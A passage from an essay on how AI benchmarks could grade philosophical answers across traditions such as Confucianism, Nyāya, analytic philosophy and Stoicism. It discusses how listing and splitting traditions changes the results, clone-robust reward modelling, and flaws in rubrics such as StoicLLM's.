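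Three builders could therefore admit "African philosophy" and mean three different things by it. One who followed Tempels would ask whether an answer is faithful to what a people believe, which is close to a test of anthropology. One who followed Hountondji would compare the answer with published arguments by African philosophers, and one who followed Oruka would compare it with interview transcripts. The critics of ethnophilosophy also disagree with each other. Ajari (2015), in *Née du désastre*, rejects what he sees as Hountondji's scientism and sides with Fabien Eboussi Boulaga, another critic, who interprets African traditions in ethical and existential terms. An outside builder would have no good way to choose among these views without asking specialists, and the choice of specialists would largely determine which view the builder adopted.

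### The challenge to philosophy departments

Garfield and Van Norden (2016) attacked the test of university recognition in *If Philosophy Won't Diversify, Let's Call It What It Really Is*, published in the *New York Times* that May. They reported that only 10% of the 118 philosophy doctoral programmes in the United States and Canada had a specialist in Chinese philosophy on their regular faculty. They proposed that any department that regularly taught only Western philosophy should rename itself "Department of European and American Philosophy".

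Garfield and Van Norden also answered the objection that nobody asks for departments of Euro-American mathematics. They argued that mathematicians everywhere do much the same thing, while other philosophical traditions offer distinctive solutions and pose problems that Western philosophers have not addressed. If they are right, a grading scheme that leaves out these traditions has a gap in its standards, whether or not it is also unfair to the people who work in them.

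Brian Leiter replied on his blog, in *Anglophone departments aren't "Departments of European and American Philosophy"* (2016), that the departments share a style of doing philosophy, which is also gaining ground in parts of Asia. Geography does not explain their curriculum, he wrote, since many leading departments also neglect European philosophy after Hegel and most have nobody who teaches nineteenth-century American philosophy. This is a good objection to the proposed name. But it does little to defend the departments as judges of which traditions to admit, because if they recognize only one style, their approval mostly shows that a tradition resembles it.

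A comment under Leiter's post illustrates the circularity. An anonymous commenter, signing as "ArgumentsMatter", argued that non-Western and continental writers more often leave premises unstated, that such arguments are usually worse, and that these traditions therefore deserve less attention. Others objected that nobody could responsibly generalize like this about hundreds of thinkers over thousands of years. Another comment suggests a better explanation for the apparent difference in quality. Scholars have spent decades, and sometimes centuries, recasting Aristotle, Leibniz and Kant to fit current methods, and teachers now present Descartes with numbered premises. Philosophers whose work hasn't had this treatment look less rigorous by comparison.

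Tampio, in *Not all things wise and good are philosophy*, defended a narrower use of the word "philosophy". He wrote that Confucius may be worth reading, but that calling him a philosopher stretches the term too far. Tampio contrasted Confucius, who taught respect for elders, with Socrates, who ridicules the old man Cephalus for his poor grasp of justice at the start of Plato's *Republic*. Indian Philosophy Blog's *Where is Philosophy?* (2016) replied that Tampio had not discussed Indian philosophy, which may supply several counterexamples. Nyāya, with its rules of debate, is an obvious one. Tampio's contrast may fit one passage of the *Analects*, but it is a poor reason to exclude everything that developed outside Plato's influence.

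Another reply questioned whether departments should have any say in which traditions count. *Diversifying the Philosophical Curriculum* (2016) accuses Garfield and Van Norden of conflating American departments with philosophy as a discipline. It argues that the discipline already includes everyone who actively works in it, whether or not Americans recognize them. This is reasonable, but a builder who accepts it still has to identify those people.

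### Strict tests and loose tests

If a scheme's builders require philosophy to have a system and recognizable subfields, they adopt a fairly recent version of one tradition's idea of philosophy before anyone has graded an answer. Applied evenly, the requirement would also exclude parts of the Western canon. Defoort notes that universities teach Nietzsche and the late Wittgenstein as philosophy, even though their writings strikingly resemble those of the Daoist Zhuangzi and of Confucius, respectively. If the builders relax the requirement enough to admit every collection of wise sayings, they must also admit biblical parables, and Defoort thinks a concept of philosophy that broad means almost nothing.

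A loose test also makes the scheme easier to game. Each added tradition reduces the influence of the others, so the developers of System A would have a reason to find one whose standards favor their system and argue for including it.

The builders can avoid part of the dilemma if they don't try to define philosophy. A grading scheme needs standards that are relevant to the questions and that somebody can apply to the answers. Confucians who dislike the label "philosophy" could supply such standards without accepting it. But the builders would still have to explain why Confucian standards are relevant to a question about personal identity and accounting standards are not. *Why Mencius was a Philosopher* (2016) expresses doubt that anyone can draw such a line around philosophy in an interesting way without begging the question.

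### Ways around the dilemma

One proposal relies on family resemblance, Wittgenstein's idea that members of a category can have overlapping similarities without all sharing any one feature. Chess, football and patience are all games, though it is hard to name a feature that makes them so. By this standard, Confucius could count because he resembles Wittgenstein, and Nyāya because it resembles Aristotle. But both comparisons start from a Western philosopher. Even Adamson, who says that European features should not be the litmus test, presents Nyāya and the Mohists as obvious philosophy because they look so much like European examples. He adds that unfamiliar material can stretch the concept, as when Confucian ideas about ritual led him to look for ritual in Greek philosophy. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so someone still has to decide which similarities matter.

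Rein Raud, who debated Defoort in 2006, proposed six criteria for philosophy based on its social role rather than on a way of thinking. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Raud and Defoort (or, Defoort continued)* lists them. They include identifiable authors, dialogue between thinkers, independence from worldly powers and tolerance of disagreement. Raud argues that much of the Chinese tradition meets them. They would exclude ethnophilosophy because communal beliefs have no identifiable author, a reason Hountondji would recognize. But Raud drew up the list to fit the whole Western tradition, which therefore passes automatically. One commenter objected that what counts as philosophy under the list depends mostly on his criterion about explaining the nature of things, which leaves out ethics, politics and logic.

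Defoort herself uses the family metaphor differently. To some extent, she argues, "philosophy" functions like a surname, which people inherit without having to meet a definition. Adopting a group of newcomers upsets the relatives because none of them can say exactly why they deserve the name. If she is right, the obvious procedure is to let existing members vote on candidates. One advantage is that identifiable people have to give reasons and can change their minds. The post on Raud and Defoort describes how the head of a philosophy department once asked its writer for sources to support a new position in Chinese philosophy. He recommended Feng's history and a sourcebook by Wing-tsit Chan, and the department got its position. Both works, however, present Chinese thought in a form that fits Western categories, so the department accepted a version of it that already looked familiar.

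The order in which a scheme admits traditions also matters. Suppose that analytic philosophy and Nyāya are the founding members of the invented scheme, so that A leads by 80 to 60. If they admit Confucianism, A still leads by 70 to 61.7. B moves ahead only when they add phenomenology. The founders could therefore accept one new tradition, appear open-minded and still determine the winner by rejecting the next.

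Admitting a tradition provisionally and then reviewing it looks more promising. A commenter on the same blog suggests reading Chinese thought as philosophy unless someone can show that this does harm, for instance to our understanding of the texts. The commenter draws on John Stuart Mill, who defended individual liberty partly because people learn from many experiments in living. In a grading scheme, the builders would admit a tradition for a fixed period, publish results with and without it, and then check how well its part of the scheme worked. They could use a test from the MoReBench developers to see whether the tradition's rubric separates weak, average and strong work by people trained in that tradition.

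This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to exclude a tradition, and it makes mistakes easier to correct. It won't keep out every dubious tradition, because a well-organized pseudo-philosophy could produce a rubric that its followers apply consistently. The review could also be unfair to traditions whose members disagree about what good work is. If it tests whether graders agree, phenomenologists might fail where a small, disciplined school would pass. The builders should therefore announce before the trial what would count as failure. They should also apply the same review to analytic philosophy, whose place on the list would otherwise never be reviewed.

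## Where one tradition ends and another begins

Someone who includes Confucianism in a grading scheme must still decide whether to count it as one entry or several. Mencius and Xunzi, the most influential early Confucians after Confucius himself, disagreed about whether human nature is good, so a scheme could reasonably give each a separate rubric. But two entries would also give Confucians two votes. History books contain ready-made lists of schools, but the people who compiled them had their own purposes and divided the same thinkers in different ways.

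### Sima Tan's six groups

The best-known list for early China comes from Sima Tan (died 110 BCE), grand astrologer at the Han court. He distinguished Yinyang (experts on cosmic cycles), Ru (Confucians), Mo (Mohists), Fajia (usually translated as Legalists), Mingjia (Sophists) and Daojia (Daoists). Smith (2003), in *Sima Tan and the Invention of Daoism, "Legalism," et cetera*, argues that these were not existing schools. In the preceding centuries, only the Ru and Mo had been groups that outsiders could readily identify, and Smith found no source that mentions a living Mohist in the early Han. Earlier writers had classified doctrines by founding teacher, but Tan classified them by content and seems to have coined the last three labels himself.

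Tan wanted to persuade Emperor Wu to rule by Daoist methods. He criticized each of the other five groups, picked out something worth keeping from each, and presented the Daoists as the people who combined all of it. He was harshest on the Ru, his strongest rivals. He reduced their teaching to the proper ranking of ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, and left out humanity and duty. According to Smith, Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi would not have recognized themselves in the description.

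Tan used *jia* to mean people with expertise in something, so Csikszentmihalyi and Zheng translate the title of his essay as "Essential Points of the Six Kinds of Expertise". The *jia* became schools about a century later, when Liu Xiang and his son Liu Xin catalogued the imperial library. They needed categories for books, so they sorted the masters' writings into ten *jia*, reusing Tan's six names and assigning authors to each. Tan's own son, the historian Sima Qian, had not grouped the Legalists together. He gave Lord Shang his own chapter and put Han Fei in one with Laozi and Zhuangzi, whom later readers call Daoists.

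Kern (2015) notes that the intellectual history of the early masters depends largely on the histories that contain these accounts. Someone building a grading scheme who takes "Legalism" from an encyclopedia may therefore be unknowingly using a category created by a librarian.

In the third century BCE, Han Fei divided the field much more finely, counting eight kinds of Ru, including one for Mencius and one for Xunzi, and three kinds of Mo. He used this count to argue that a wise ruler should accept none of them, because each group claimed to be its founder's true heir and nobody could bring the founders back to settle the matter.

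### Indian lists of six

Modern introductions usually present Nyāya as one of six orthodox systems of Indian philosophy, together with Vaiśeṣika, Sāṃkhya, Yoga, Mīmāṃsā and Vedānta. "Orthodox" roughly means that a system accepts the authority of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. According to Ogura's *The Ā’īn-i Akbarī and Western Indology* (2024), however, Sanskrit surveys from the sixth to the fifteenth centuries did not classify these six as the orthodox systems. The earliest known work to do so is the *Ā'īn-i Akbarī*, a sixteenth-century Persian account of the Mughal emperor Akbar's administration.

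The Jain scholar Haribhadra had also counted six systems much earlier, but his list was different. *Epitome of Jainism* lists them as Buddhism, Nyāya, Sāṃkhya, Jainism, Vaiśeṣika and Mīmāṃsā. It adds that he really described eight, because he placed Yoga under Sāṃkhya and Vedānta under Mīmāṃsā. Lindtner explains in *Jambu Jyoti* that Haribhadra distinguished the systems by their deities and by the number and nature of the basic principles they accepted. Haribhadra also judged his opponents' views from the Jain standpoint that reality has many sides, rejecting some as illogical and accepting others as partly true.

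The *Sarvadarśanasaṃgraha*, or "Compendium of All Philosophies", dates from fourteenth-century south India and covers sixteen systems in its usual form. It ranks them from the materialists at the bottom to non-dualist Vedānta, the view that only one reality ultimately exists, at the top. The four main Buddhist schools share a chapter, while several schools devoted to the god Śiva have one each. A grading scheme that gave every chapter equal weight would therefore give the Śaiva schools several times the combined weight of the Buddhist schools.

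### The analytic–continental line

The split between analytic and continental philosophy is more recent, and philosophers still dispute it. One problem is that "analytic" refers to a method and "continental" to a place. The British philosopher Bernard Williams compared the distinction to sorting cars into front-wheel drive and Japanese. Gottlob Frege, whose logic was a starting point for analytic philosophy, was German, and the logical positivists of the Vienna Circle worked in Austria.

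English-speaking philosophers mostly used "continental" for work other than their own, and the label covers phenomenologists, Marxists and Derrida, who often have little in common. So philosophers who chose the same tradition in the PhilPapers Survey may not share a standard for good work.

The divisions have a basis in real disagreements. The Ru and the Mo knew they were rivals, and Nyāya authors argued with Buddhists. But those disagreements can support several different lists of traditions. The invented example mixes levels, because analytic philosophy is one side of the modern Western divide, phenomenology is only part of the other side, and Nyāya is one of many Indian schools.

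### How splitting changes the result

How a scheme divides traditions affects the score because, under equal weights, a tradition gains influence when the builder splits it. With n entries, each has a weight of 1/n. If the builder splits one into m entries that apply identical standards, their combined weight is m/(n + m − 1). Splitting one of four traditions in two therefore raises its share from 25% to 40%, and the other three fall to 20% each.

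The table shows how Systems A and B fare when the list of traditions changes but the graders' marks stay the same. When a tradition is divided, each part keeps the scores given to the whole.

| List of traditions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original four | 62.5 | 63.75 |
| Analytic philosophy split in two | 68 | 63 |
| Phenomenology split in two | 58 | 65 |
| Nyāya split in two | 64 | 63 |
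| Confucianism split into Han Fei's eight groups | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| Confucianism and Nyāya merged as "non-Western" | 63.3 | 64.2 |

Splitting a tradition helps whichever system its graders prefer, as long as their preference is stronger than the current average. The third split could easily happen by accident. Haribhadra listed Vaiśeṣika separately from Nyāya, although the two are closely allied and later authors often combined them. If a builder copied his list, and the Vaiśeṣika graders agreed with the Nyāya graders, A would win.

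Merging the Confucian and Nyāya traditions into one "non-Western" entry has the opposite effect, reducing their joint share from a half to a third. The combined entry scores A at 60 and B at 62.5. B stays ahead, but the merged scores don't show that the Confucian graders prefer B by 15 points while the Nyāya graders prefer A by 10.

A simple repair is to set a family's total share before dividing it. If analytic philosophy keeps its 25%, each half gets 12.5% and B still wins by 1.25 points. This works once everyone agrees on the families. But one builder may start with "Western" and "non-Western" and another with the original four, and the size of each family's share is a separate choice.

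Splitting a tradition into two entries can also be legitimate. If two analytic schools judge essays differently, a second entry adds information that a single average would lose. The case for correcting for a split is strongest when the new entry repeats an old one, and it weakens as their standards diverge.

### My Favourite Theory

Philosophers have met a similar problem in the study of moral uncertainty, which asks what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you find most probable. Suppose you put 60% of your credence, or degree of belief, in consequentialism, which you think permits you to eat a factory-farmed steak, and 40% in a deontological theory that forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, you may eat the steak.

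Then you notice that consequentialism comes in two versions, one that judges individual acts by their results and one that judges general rules by theirs. You find them equally likely, and both permit the steak. Each version now has 30%, so the deontological theory is your favourite and you must order the salad, even though you have only changed how you count the theories.

Splitting weakens consequentialism here because you divided a fixed 60% between its two versions. Under equal weights, splitting strengthens a tradition because every new entry gets a full share. A procedure that adds the shares back together, such as a moral parliament with seats in proportion to credence, can largely avoid the weakening.

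In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) defends a proposal he and Olle Torpman made in 2014, which treats two theories as versions of the same theory only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. William MacAskill objected with the example of someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. This person doesn't know how much more the benefits matter, and so spreads their belief over many versions, each with less credence than utilitarianism. Under My Favourite Theory, this person should therefore act as a utilitarian, even when every version of prioritarianism recommends something else.

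Gustafsson replies that the objection depends on one of two assumptions. One is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule can lead them through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off. The other is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. If they do, there must be a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can use it. He thinks individuation is not a very worrying problem. He rejects My Favourite Theory instead because following it can commit someone to a plan with a worse expected result than an available alternative, according to every theory they have any credence in.

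His reply is clever, but it gives little help to someone building a grading scheme. It shows that a good grouping principle must exist if our intuitions about grouping are right, but it doesn't identify it. People also have different intuitions about how to group traditions. Gustafsson and Torpman's own principle would count two schools as one only if their graders could never disagree about a piece of work, which would make almost every philosopher a separate school. If each school had equal weight, the analytic philosophers in the PhilPapers sample would then have more than twelve times the influence of the continental ones.

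By contrast, Christian Tarsney's variant, as Gustafsson reports it, combines theories as far as their content allows us to compare their values, then follows the most plausible group. A grading scheme could similarly combine traditions with comparable standards, but philosophers disagree about which traditions those are.

### One theory or three

The number of theories a grader counts can also depend on what the grader is looking at. Derek Parfit, for example, argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism agree about which acts are wrong. He described their supporters as "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Readers disagree about whether this leaves three theories or one.

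On the first reading, the theories give identical verdicts for different reasons, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone which theory is correct. That is awkward for Parfit, who hoped that agreement would support the existence of moral truths. On the second reading, there is only the Triple Theory, under which an act is wrong when a principle that passes all three tests forbids it. Parfit has then arguably replaced the three traditions instead of reconciling them.

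If Parfit is right about the verdicts, a scheme that graded only conclusions could reasonably give the three theories one vote. A scheme that grades reasoning, as *MoReBench* does, would still have reason to count them separately. "Nobody could reasonably reject this rule" and "this rule would have the best results" are different arguments, and an answer may defend one well and the other badly. Gustafsson and Torpman's principle compares only what theories prescribe, so it would merge the three. That seems too coarse for grading essays.

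### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have studied duplicates more formally. Tideman introduced a condition called independence of clones in 1987, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang recount in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). He defined candidates as clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Roughly, under this condition, adding a clone of a candidate should not change who wins, except that one clone may replace another.

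The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower, violates this condition. Suppose the four traditions in the example rank the systems instead of scoring them. The analytic and Nyāya graders put A first, the other two put B first, and the systems tie with 2 points each. Now A's developer enters a second version, A2, which every tradition ranks just below A. A gets 2 points from each tradition that ranks it first and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 6. B gets 4 and A2 gets 2. A now wins because all four traditions rank it above A2, while only two rank B above A2.

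Procaccia and colleagues found the same weakness in a standard method of training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators choose between pairs of answers, and an algorithm infers a reward for each answer. The usual model assumes that an annotator prefers answer x to answer y with probability

P(x preferred to y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

where r is the reward. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, usually with a small penalty to keep them from growing without limit. With several groups of annotators who want different things, the result ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset. Adding ten near-copies of one answer therefore adds ten easy wins for any answer that usually beats it and ten likely losses for any answer that doesn't. The rewards can change even though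 the annotators' preferences are the same.

The proposed repair weights each answer by how unusual it is. If every possible answer is a point on a map, with similar answers close together, an answer's weight is the share of the map that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The algorithm then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. Near-copies divide one area between them, so they don't each count in full.

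In an example from the paper, three answers at three corners of a square have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. When a fourth answer appears close to one of the 37.5% corners, that corner's total share rises to 42%. Under equal weights, it would have risen from 33% to 50%.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to such near-copies, unlike the standard one. However small a change in the rewards we are willing to tolerate, a new answer that is close enough to an existing one will keep the change within that limit under the weighted method. The proof assumes that every annotator gives similar rewards to similar answers and that the data reflect the population's true preferences. The guarantee does not cover answers that are only somewhat alike, and two philosophical schools will rarely be closer than that.

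They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris, with GPT-4o mini writing the descriptions and playing three types of annotator. Under the standard method, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions of art did after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method's averages barely changed. This was one prompt with simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

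### Candidates and voters

The clones in this research are answers that annotators compare, so the theory applies directly to the systems being graded rather than to the traditions that judge them. A scheme that ranks systems against each other needs protection from copies like A2, but one that scores each system separately out of 100 does not, because adding a copy of A doesn't change the scores of A or B.

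The analogy is weaker for traditions. In an ordinary election, it would be plainly unfair to count a thousand voters as one person because they share an opinion. If an entry in the scheme stands for the people who work in a tradition, a larger tradition may have a fair claim to more votes. If it stands for a distinct standard of good work, a second entry with the same standard adds nothing, and the scheme's builders have good reason to discount it. They need to decide which of these an entry represents before they can call splitting a distortion.

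If entries represent standards, the main idea behind the published proof still applies, although the theorem itself covers learned rewards for answers, not averages over judges. Suppose the builders place traditions on a map where neighbouring traditions give similar scores to any essay, and weight each tradition by its share of the map. A near-copy of analytic philosophy would then take most of its share from analytic philosophy, so the weighted average should hardly change.

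In the example of the square, the newcomer gets 39.5% and leaves the original answer with 2.5%, because the newcomer lies slightly nearer the middle. This matters little when the two are almost identical, but it would be troubling for traditions, because a long-established one could lose nearly all its influence to a recent offshoot with somewhat more moderate standards.

### Choosing a measure of similarity

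Mapping philosophical traditions requires a measure of the distance between them. For written answers, Procaccia and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. No comparable convention exists for traditions. If the builders merge the two most similar traditions and average their scores, different measures can select different pairs to merge and so produce different winners.

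Grouping traditions by geography could merge analytic philosophy with phenomenology as "Western", and B would win by 63.3 to 61.7. Grouping them by a shared interest in explicit rules of argument would merge analytic philosophy with Nyāya, and B would win by 65 to 56.7. To avoid such judgments, the scheme's designers might just compare the graders' scores. The closest pair is then phenomenology, where A scores 40 and B scores 70, and Confucianism, where A scores 50 and B scores 65. If these two are merged, A wins by 68.3 to 62.5.

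The score-based measure looks the most objective but has a serious flaw, because it treats agreement between traditions as duplication whether they reached the same judgment separately or learned it from the same handbook. Phenomenologists in Germany and Confucians in China developed their standards largely independently, so if both prefer B, their agreement may be a good reason to think that B's work is better.

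To tell these cases apart, the builders would have to look at the reasons graders give, or at which texts and teachers the traditions share. If they used the historical evidence, they would again be relying on people who classified the schools, such as Sima Tan and Haribhadra. Comparing reasons seems more promising, but someone must decide when two reasons are the same, and a Confucian and an analytic philosopher might disagree about that too.

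The weighted method also requires a choice about how to define the whole space of possible answers. Procaccia and colleagues used a many-dimensional cube. They report similar results with other definitions, and acknowledge that theirs is not the only workable weighting. With only a handful of traditions, the boundary of the space could matter a great deal. An eccentric sect might have a huge share of the space simply because nobody else thinks as it does. A developer who could no longer gain from adding copies of a favourable tradition could look for a favourable eccentric one instead.

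## How a tradition's standards become a rubric

Once the builders have chosen the traditions, they need a way to score an answer by each tradition's standards. Few traditions have a marking guide, so someone has to choose texts or people to represent the tradition, extract standards from them, phrase these as criteria, and check the criteria with people who work in the tradition. Each step can leave out part of the tradition's standards or add to them.

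### From texts to criteria

The choice of text largely determines which standards a builder finds. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether AI advice upholds a user's religion, bases its 52 Buddhist scenarios mainly on the *Dhammapada*, an anthology of 423 verses about conduct and taming the mind. Its developers chose the book because versions survive in all the main branches of Buddhism, and they added texts from particular schools, including Zen and Pure Land. This is a sensible way to represent Buddhists in general, but a builder who wanted to grade Buddhist philosophy might start from Nāgārjuna, who argued that nothing has a nature of its own. The resulting rubric would be about argument instead of conduct.

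Extracting a tradition's standards usually means restating them in more familiar terms. *PICACO* (2025), a method for making language models respect several values at once, represents Confucianism by four values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. It equates *ren*, or humaneness, with benevolence, and likens *yi*, or rightness, to conformity. Yet its own summary says that *yi* goes beyond following rules and requires creative insight. The *Xunzi*, an early Confucian text, tells people to follow *yi* rather than their father when the two conflict. An answer that gave this advice could lose marks under a rubric based on the four values.

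Splitting a criterion into parts can also give credit for conduct that a tradition doesn't recommend. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) tells its rubric writers to split any criterion that joins several conditions with "and", so that a judge can give each part a clear pass or fail. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises people to remonstrate gently with their parents. Split in two, this advice becomes "objects to the parents' plan" and "remains respectful". An answer that recommends a rude objection then gets half the marks, and so does one that recommends polite silence, although Confucius recommended neither.

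Finally, the builders can ask practitioners whether the criteria are the right ones. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes rubrics as measuring instruments and points to a method that Lawshe published in 1975, in which a panel votes on whether each item is essential. His content validity ratio is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the size of the panel and nₑ is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does and 0 if exactly half do. Builders who keep only the items with high ratios will get a rubric that most of the panel can accept, but they will also remove whatever the tradition is currently arguing about.

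### What different traditions prize

A University of Washington instructor's rubric for philosophy papers illustrates the analytic approach. It gives half of its 100 points to reconstructing an argument and raising an objection. For full marks, the writer must supply any unstated premises the argument needs and say whether the objection attacks a premise or an inference. If a user asked an AI system whether we should fear death, a good answer by this standard might set out Epicurus's argument that death cannot harm us and then identify its weakest premise.

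Other traditions value commentary on a root text, a work that later members treat as authoritative. In the *Analects*, a student asks Confucius about death, and he replies that someone who does not yet understand life cannot understand death. A Confucian grader could reasonably ask whether an AI's answer explains that remark faithfully and connects it with the rest of the book. Originality matters less here, at least officially, since Confucius describes himself as someone who transmits and does not invent. By contrast, the University at Buffalo's *Undergraduate Grading Rubrics* reserves the top mark for a thesis that is novel, among other things.

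Phenomenologists look for an accurate description of experience. In *Ideas* (1913), Husserl asks philosophers to accept what experience presents just as it presents itself, and to claim nothing beyond that. An answer in this spirit would describe how the prospect of one's own death affects how one experiences ordinary plans before offering any theory of harm.

In the *Tractatus*, Ludwig Wittgenstein treats philosophy as an activity that clarifies thoughts rather than producing doctrines. He also remarks that death is not an event in life, which suggests that the user's question may rest on a confusion. Historians usually count Wittgenstein as an analytic philosopher, but his book would score badly on the Washington rubric. To get full marks for style, a writer must restate every metaphor in literal language, and near the end of the *Tractatus* Wittgenstein compares his own sentences to a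 ladder that the reader must throw away after climbing it.

The Stoic teacher Epictetus would not consider any of this writing enough. According to *The Handbook*, a summary of his teaching, someone who takes pride in explaining Chrysippus, the school's great theorist, has become a grammarian instead of a philosopher, and the only thing to be proud of is putting the lessons into practice. A grader who sees only a text cannot check whether anyone has done so. Builders could follow readers for a year to find out whether they fear death less, but this would be expensive. It is also unclear what it would mean for a language model itself to live by Stoic precepts.

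### How the conception of philosophy changes the verdict on AI

These differences also affect how good AI systems seem to be at philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* discusses the view of Williamson, a former Oxford professor of logic, that philosophy is a science much like the others and advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If he is right, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. Wei Dai, who wrote the post about six-fingered hands, is sceptical. He argues that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. *Automating philosophy* considers Dai more likely to be right, and uses "philosophy" to mean analytic philosophy.

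Williamson and Dai both seem to think of philosophy as building general theories. One participant in the debate pointed out that the verdict on AI is more favourable if Wittgenstein was right that philosophy clarifies and criticizes language. People already use language models for this, and AI companies have strong incentives to keep improving them at it. On this view, models may soon match the best human philosophers by helping people out of their confusions, without producing a general theory.

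This argument moves too quickly from editing to philosophy. A model can make a confused question read more smoothly without resolving the confusion, so a Wittgensteinian rubric would have to test whether readers became less puzzled. But the argument does show that two competent graders could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is good at philosophy.

### The StoicLLM rubric

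*StoicLLM*, published in May 2026, shows the whole process on a small scale. The researchers trained two small language models on up to 300 passages from Seneca and Epictetus, then had three LLM judges grade answers to 100 open-ended questions. Claude drafted the rubric from an encyclopedia entry, and the researchers edited it. They describe no review by specialists in Stoicism, and they acknowledge that certifying philosophical fidelity would need expert human evaluation.

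Each criterion is worth 1 to 5 points. The last column shows the average for the highest-scoring model, a version of Qwen3 that received example answers in its prompt instead of extra training.

| Group | Criterion | What earns a high mark | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Virtue as the highest good | Treats virtue as the supreme or sole good | 4.12 |
| Content | Indifference to externals | Treats wealth, health and reputation as irrelevant to well-being | 4.72 |
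| Content | Rational self-governance | Separates what is up to us from what is not | 4.89 |
| Content | Acceptance of fate and nature | Accepts events as part of a rational cosmic order | 3.30 |
| Content | Mastery over passions | Traces emotional disturbance to false judgments of value | 4.11 |
| Content | Cosmopolitan and social duty | Expresses duty to all of humanity | 1.82 |
| Voice | Stoic lexicon and framing | Uses Stoic terms and concepts | 4.85 |
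| Voice | Stylistic resemblance | Sounds like Seneca, Epictetus or Marcus Aurelius | 4.25 |

The three writers in the last row all lived under the Roman Empire, more than two centuries after Chrysippus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*, later readers know them best because no complete work by any of the first three heads of the school survives, although ancient sources credit Chrysippus with more than 150. The Roman authors wrote mostly about ethics and little about the theory behind it.

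The rubric has the same slant. According to the encyclopedia, Stoics divided philosophy into logic, physics and ethics, and the orthodox view was that a good life requires mastering all three. The rubric includes physics only as the rational cosmic order that people should accept, and it omits logic. A treatise on valid inference, even one by Chrysippus, could therefore score close to the minimum.

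Some of the Stoic ethics is also slightly wrong. According to the encyclopedia, Stoics held that virtue is the *only* good, while rival schools counted health and wealth as lesser goods. The first criterion accepts virtue as the "supreme or sole good", so an answer could meet it by giving the rivals' position, though that answer should fail the second criterion. Mainstream Stoics also called health a preferred indifferent, meaning that it is usually worth pursuing even though it makes no difference to happiness. The second criterion doesn't require this point, so an answer could treat health and disease as equally worth choosing, a position Chrysippus explicitly rejected, and still earn full marks. The term "preferred" appears only in the list of Stoic vocabulary.

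Voice accounts for a quarter of the points. Without it, the best model's lead over the best specially trained model falls from a little over 1 point to about 0.6. Scores for Stoic vocabulary correlate at 0.82 with scores for rational self-governance, the highest correlation between any two criteria. Good answers may have both qualities, or the judges may be mistaking Stoic words for Stoic thought.

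The rubric has no criterion for how well an answer argues or how accurately it quotes. In one published sample, a trained model answers a question about screen time with a line it attributes to Lucretius, a follower of the rival Epicurean school. A Stoic could quote an Epicurean, as Seneca often did, but the rubric doesn't require judges to check whether Lucretius wrote the line.

Every model scored below 2.2 on cosmopolitan duty, and the researchers conclude that small models lack sufficient knowledge of this side of Stoicism. The low scores may partly reflect the questions, since someone who asks how to manage screen time without missing out can get sound Stoic advice that never mentions humanity. The researchers could test this by having the judges grade real passages from Seneca and Epictetus on similar topics. If those passages also scored low, the criterion would be a poor fit for the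 questions, and the models' scores would be weak evidence that they lack this knowledge.

### Whether short criteria favour analytic writing

StoicLLM's judges at least rate broad themes on a scale, whereas many other rubrics, like MoReBench's, use short yes-or-no criteria. Educators call a rubric "analytic" if it scores each criterion separately and "holistic" if it gives a single overall mark. The analytic format arguably suits analytic philosophy, though the shared name is a coincidence.

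Analytic writers put their thesis, premises and definitions where a grader can find them. The Washington rubric even counts the sentences that break its rules of style. But a phenomenological description or one of Zhuangzi's stories may succeed only as a whole, with no sentence that a judge could tick off. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that rubrics for creative writing fix their dimensions in advance, while good work can have merits that nobody anticipated, and that adding up the parts cannot reproduce a judgment that a work is right as a whole. Checklists also reward coverage, but Zhu and Lazar argue that moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

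Any tradition can state at least some of its standards as separate items, and Nyāya did so long before AI. In *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) trained language models on a form of these standards. Each inference needs five parts: a thesis, a reason, a general rule with an example, an application to the case at hand, and a conclusion. The reasoning must also name its sources of knowledge and include a check for five kinds of fallacy. A computer program can verify that all these parts are present.

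But Sathish had to change some of the standards to make them checkable. "Perception" became whatever the problem text states, which a program can confirm by matching text. "Testimony", which the *Nyāya Sūtras* define as the word of a reliable person, became general principles such as the laws of logic. No program checks for the highest good, which the opening of the *Sūtras* says comes from understanding their categories. Having the right parts is also different from reasoning well. On ten test puzzles, the larger model got every answer right but followed the required format in only four. Sathish also warns that a response can have every section and still be "empty template-filling".

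Sathish chose this tradition over Buddhist and Jain logic partly because its step-by-step structure was easier to formalize. This may be the most serious form of the bias, because builders who commit to short criteria first will tend to admit the traditions that fit those criteria.

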